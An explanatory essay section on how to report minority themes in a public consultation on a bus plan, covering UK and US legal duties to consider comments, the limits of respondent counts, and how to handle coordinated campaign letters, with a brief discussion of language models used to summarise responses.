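Many qualitative researchers don't judge a theme's importance by how often it appears. Braun and Clarke argued in their 2006 paper that a theme is important if it captures something that matters for the research question. On this view, the smartphone problem deserves a prominent place because it shows that the new service would exclude some passengers.

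The diabetes researchers made this kind of judgment when they left out themes that would tell the health centres nothing new. GPT-4o and a second OpenAI model organised the material well, but their summaries included everything, useful or not. Ronaghi and colleagues concluded that people had to make the final interpretation.

But outsiders can't easily check such a judgment. A council that wants its plan to succeed could decide that the smartphone problem isn't very meaningful. Written criteria, like the rubric for critical points, at least let a critic see which rule the council applied.

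In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) point out that summarising involves selecting and combining views, so at the extreme it becomes a way of making a decision. They argue against replacing fair and transparent decision-making procedures with language models. A model can list the minority themes, but someone accountable to the public should decide which ones go on the first page.

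### Giving minority themes room by legal duty

The law may require a public body to consider a point, however few people raise it. UK courts apply the Gunning principles to consultations, which come from a 1985 case about school reorganisation in Brent. A public body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, and give people enough information and time to respond intelligently. It must then conscientiously take the responses into account when it makes its decision.

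The UK Supreme Court endorsed these principles in R (Moseley) v London Borough of Haringey (2014). Haringey had consulted residents on reducing council tax support for poorer households after a cut in government funding. The court ruled the consultation unlawful because Haringey had presented the reduction as unavoidable and hadn't mentioned alternatives such as raising council tax or using its reserves.

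Moseley concerned what a council told residents, not how it summarised their answers. The Consultation Institute's *AI in consultation analysis* nevertheless argues from the principles that if an AI summary has omitted or mischaracterised what people said, the conscientious consideration that the law requires has not taken place.

That is probably too strict, since every summary omits something and decision-makers have always relied on summaries. In a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava, the Court of Appeal accepted that ministers can rely on officials' briefings. But a briefing has to include anything so important that the minister couldn't properly consider the matter without it. The omission there wasn't serious enough to overturn the ban. Leaving out a bus stop would presumably not be serious enough either, but leaving out a group of people who can't use the service might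 be.

The Equality Act 2010 could also apply, as it requires public bodies to have due regard to how their decisions affect people with protected characteristics. Not owning a smartphone isn't one of these, but age and disability are, and many of the 100 people may be older or disabled.

US federal agencies have a more explicit duty to consider and respond to significant comments when they make regulations, as the Supreme Court confirmed in Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association (2015). A federal appeals court had said in Home Box Office v. FCC (1977) that a comment needs an answer if it is relevant to the decision and accepting it would require a change to the proposed rule. In Ohio v. EPA (2024), the Supreme Court put an air pollution plan on hold because the agency had probably failed to answer a concern about what would happen if some states dropped out.

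These US rules don't bind a British council, but they suggest checking, for each minority theme, whether the plan would have to change if the point is right. A ranking of themes by frequency, like the one the Incubator for AI relied on when it evaluated Consult, can't show this.

The bus report can respect both the numbers and the duty by putting the smartphone problem in the executive summary and stating its size:

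> One hundred respondents (2%) said they could not book because they have no smartphone. The current proposal has no other way to book.

The position tells councillors that the point matters, and the number prevents them from thinking it was a common complaint.

### What the counts leave out

Respondents aren't a random sample of the public, so if support among them is 52%, support among residents could be 40% or 60%. *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* draws themes from Reddit posts and interviews, and warns against treating those themes as estimates of what the population thinks.

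The smartphone problem could be especially hard to measure. If most people responded online, those without a smartphone were probably less likely to take part, and their share of residents could be well above 2%. A council that needs the true figure should survey a random sample of residents and let them answer by post or telephone.

Campaigns can distort the numbers in the other direction. Suppose 600 of the 2,600 supporters sent the same letter, written by the company that hopes to run the new buses. Without those letters, support falls from 52% to 45% (2,000 of 4,400), and "just over half" is no longer true. Both figures belong in the report. The people who signed may sincerely agree with the letter, but 600 copies are weaker evidence of wide support than 600 letters written separately.

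AI makes campaigns harder to detect, because a model can produce hundreds of differently worded versions of one letter. The Consultation Institute recommends looking for coordinated responses before the analysis starts, handling them separately and recording that they exist. These responses should still be analysed, because some people add a sentence of their own to a standard letter, and software that removes duplicates could delete a comment such as "but I haven't got a smartphone" along with the copied text.
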